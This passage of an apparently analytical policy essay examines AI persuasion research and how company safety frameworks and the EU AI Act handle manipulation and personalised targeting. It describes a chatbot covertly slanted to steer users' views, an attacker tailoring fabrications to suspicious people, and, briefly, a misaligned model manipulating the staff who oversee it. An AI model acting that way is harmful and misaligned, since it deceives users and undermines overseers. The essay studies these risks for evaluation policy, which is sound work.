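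One reason is that 40% of the users the chatbot was supposed to persuade never saw it mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that touches on jobs and money and, after the first five weeks, had added features to encourage conversations about them. But the estimated effect on users who did see the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, so lack of exposure accounts for a factor of two in a roughly tenfold gap.

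Much of the rest probably comes from how brief the covert arguments were. The sentences that named basic income typically totalled 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the questions straight after it, while some of the covert arguments had been made weeks earlier.

Covert persuasion also had a drawback for whoever ran the chatbot, because its users were slightly more likely to think it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. People notice bias more easily than falsehoods. In the debater and canvasser experiments, people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

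Velez and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure how often persuasive content reaches users, as well as how persuasive it is. This seems right, because the number of victims depends on both. Suppose an attacker writes to a million people, 5% of them read the message, 20% of those readers cross the threshold, and a tenth of those who cross act on it. The attacker gets 1,000 victims. Halving either the number of readers or the share who cross would reduce that to 500.

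The eight-week experiment is a much better guide to a company that secretly slants its chatbot than to a swindler. A swindler starts the conversation, chooses the subject and can stick to it throughout, so a swindle is more like the open conversation. The experiment's chatbot also argued against each user's views, whereas a fabrication made to fit those views would support them. Someone who suspects her employer may well raise the subject with a chatbot, so a chatbot designed to feed suspicions would have less trouble finding a chance to do so.

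In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside the lab, despite the impressive experiments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. This lack of evidence is a fair reason to doubt that AI is already swinging elections, because campaigns and pollsters watch public opinion closely. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI is deceiving people in private, since most victims don't know they have been deceived, let alone by a model.

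### What the companies and the EU require

Of the three companies, only Google has a threshold for manipulation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) covers Google DeepMind's models and sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. It also sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level.

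Google calls the manipulation level exploratory and attaches no number to it. It's unclear how the level would apply to the town in the example. A model that persuades a fifth of the people has changed beliefs substantially, but whether it has done so "systematically" depends on whether Google looks at the average or at the suspicious group. The framework's section on manipulation doesn't mention tests in which the model knows its target, but Google says its evaluators try to give models the tools and other enhancements that a realistic threat would involve. These could include a file on the target, but the evaluators don't have to provide one.

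OpenAI used to have a threshold for persuasion but dropped it. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, and persuasion isn't one of them. OpenAI instead handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model.

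OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, because the fact that society also needs to respond doesn't excuse the company from responding. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

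The old threshold would have been a poor guide to fabrications in any case. To count as "critical", a model had to be able to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests. A model that could convince every suspicious person in the town but nobody else would have fallen far short of that, even though an attacker with a list of those people wouldn't need it to convince anyone else.

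Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. None covers people who use a model to manipulate the public. The policy mentions manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do, for instance to the staff who oversee it. Anthropic leaves harms it considers less than catastrophic to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

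Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, but, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An ethical experiment can't significantly harm its participants, so it can't show directly that a model meets this condition. Akbulut and colleagues measured milder outcomes instead, partly because small harms to many individuals could add up to a large harm to society.

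The other is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show how they comply with the Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must keep analysing and reducing each risk until it is acceptable.

The Code also comes closest to addressing tailoring. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes influencing large populations or important decision-makers through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting" (quoted by the European Partnership for Democracy, EPD (2025)). If a company tested its model without giving it personal information, a regulator could reasonably ask how the company had assessed personalised targeting. But the Code leaves the choice of tests largely to the companies, and neither it nor any of the three company frameworks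 specifically requires a test in which the model is told what its target believes.

### Should such tests be compulsory?

One argument against this testing is that personalization has produced only small gains so far. In the largest experiments, it added less than half a point, while telling a model to use facts added more than two. Evaluators with limited time might learn more by measuring how often manipulative messages reach people or how easily users can get around a model's safeguards.

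The tests also need many people. At $2.50 per conversation, the 3,140 participants needed to detect a 2-point gain from tailoring would cost about $8,000. But King reports that Google DeepMind found success in one domain didn't predict success in another, so one test may not be enough. Repeating it in three domains in each of three countries would take about 28,000 people and $71,000. Testing whether suspicious people are more affected in all nine settings would take about 113,000 people and $283,000, not counting staff and ethical review.

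These sums are small for a company that trains frontier models, so money is a weak objection. A stronger objection is that 113,000 people would be deceived, even if they were carefully debriefed. The results could also be dangerous. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* withholds most of its transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with how much each person was persuaded could help someone train a more persuasive model. Transcripts that also recorded each person's suspicions would be even more useful to a scammer.

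The case for compulsory tests is that the small gains from personalization were found with arguments about public policy, not with falsehoods made to fit a suspicion. Excusing companies from testing such falsehoods because of those results assumes that personalization affects both similarly, and the much larger gains in phishing trials give some reason to doubt that. A small average gain could also hide a large one among the few people an attacker would look for.

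Companies are also unusually well placed to cause this kind of harm themselves, because a chatbot that remembers months of conversations may know what its user suspects in more detail than any outsider could. A test in which the model talks to strangers and has no personal data about them doesn't resemble that product.

Requiring the full test for every model would be excessive on present evidence, but a smaller test would still be reasonable. Companies that already test manipulation on people could report their results by starting belief, and the effect under selection, at almost no extra cost. They could also add one tailored arm in the domain where the generic persuader does best, which for Gemini 3 Pro was finance. A company would run the larger test with suspicious people if the upper end of the confidence interval for the tailoring gain implied more additional victims than the company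 or regulator had agreed beforehand to accept. It would repeat the smaller test when a new model proved clearly more persuasive or when a product gained access to more of its users' personal history.
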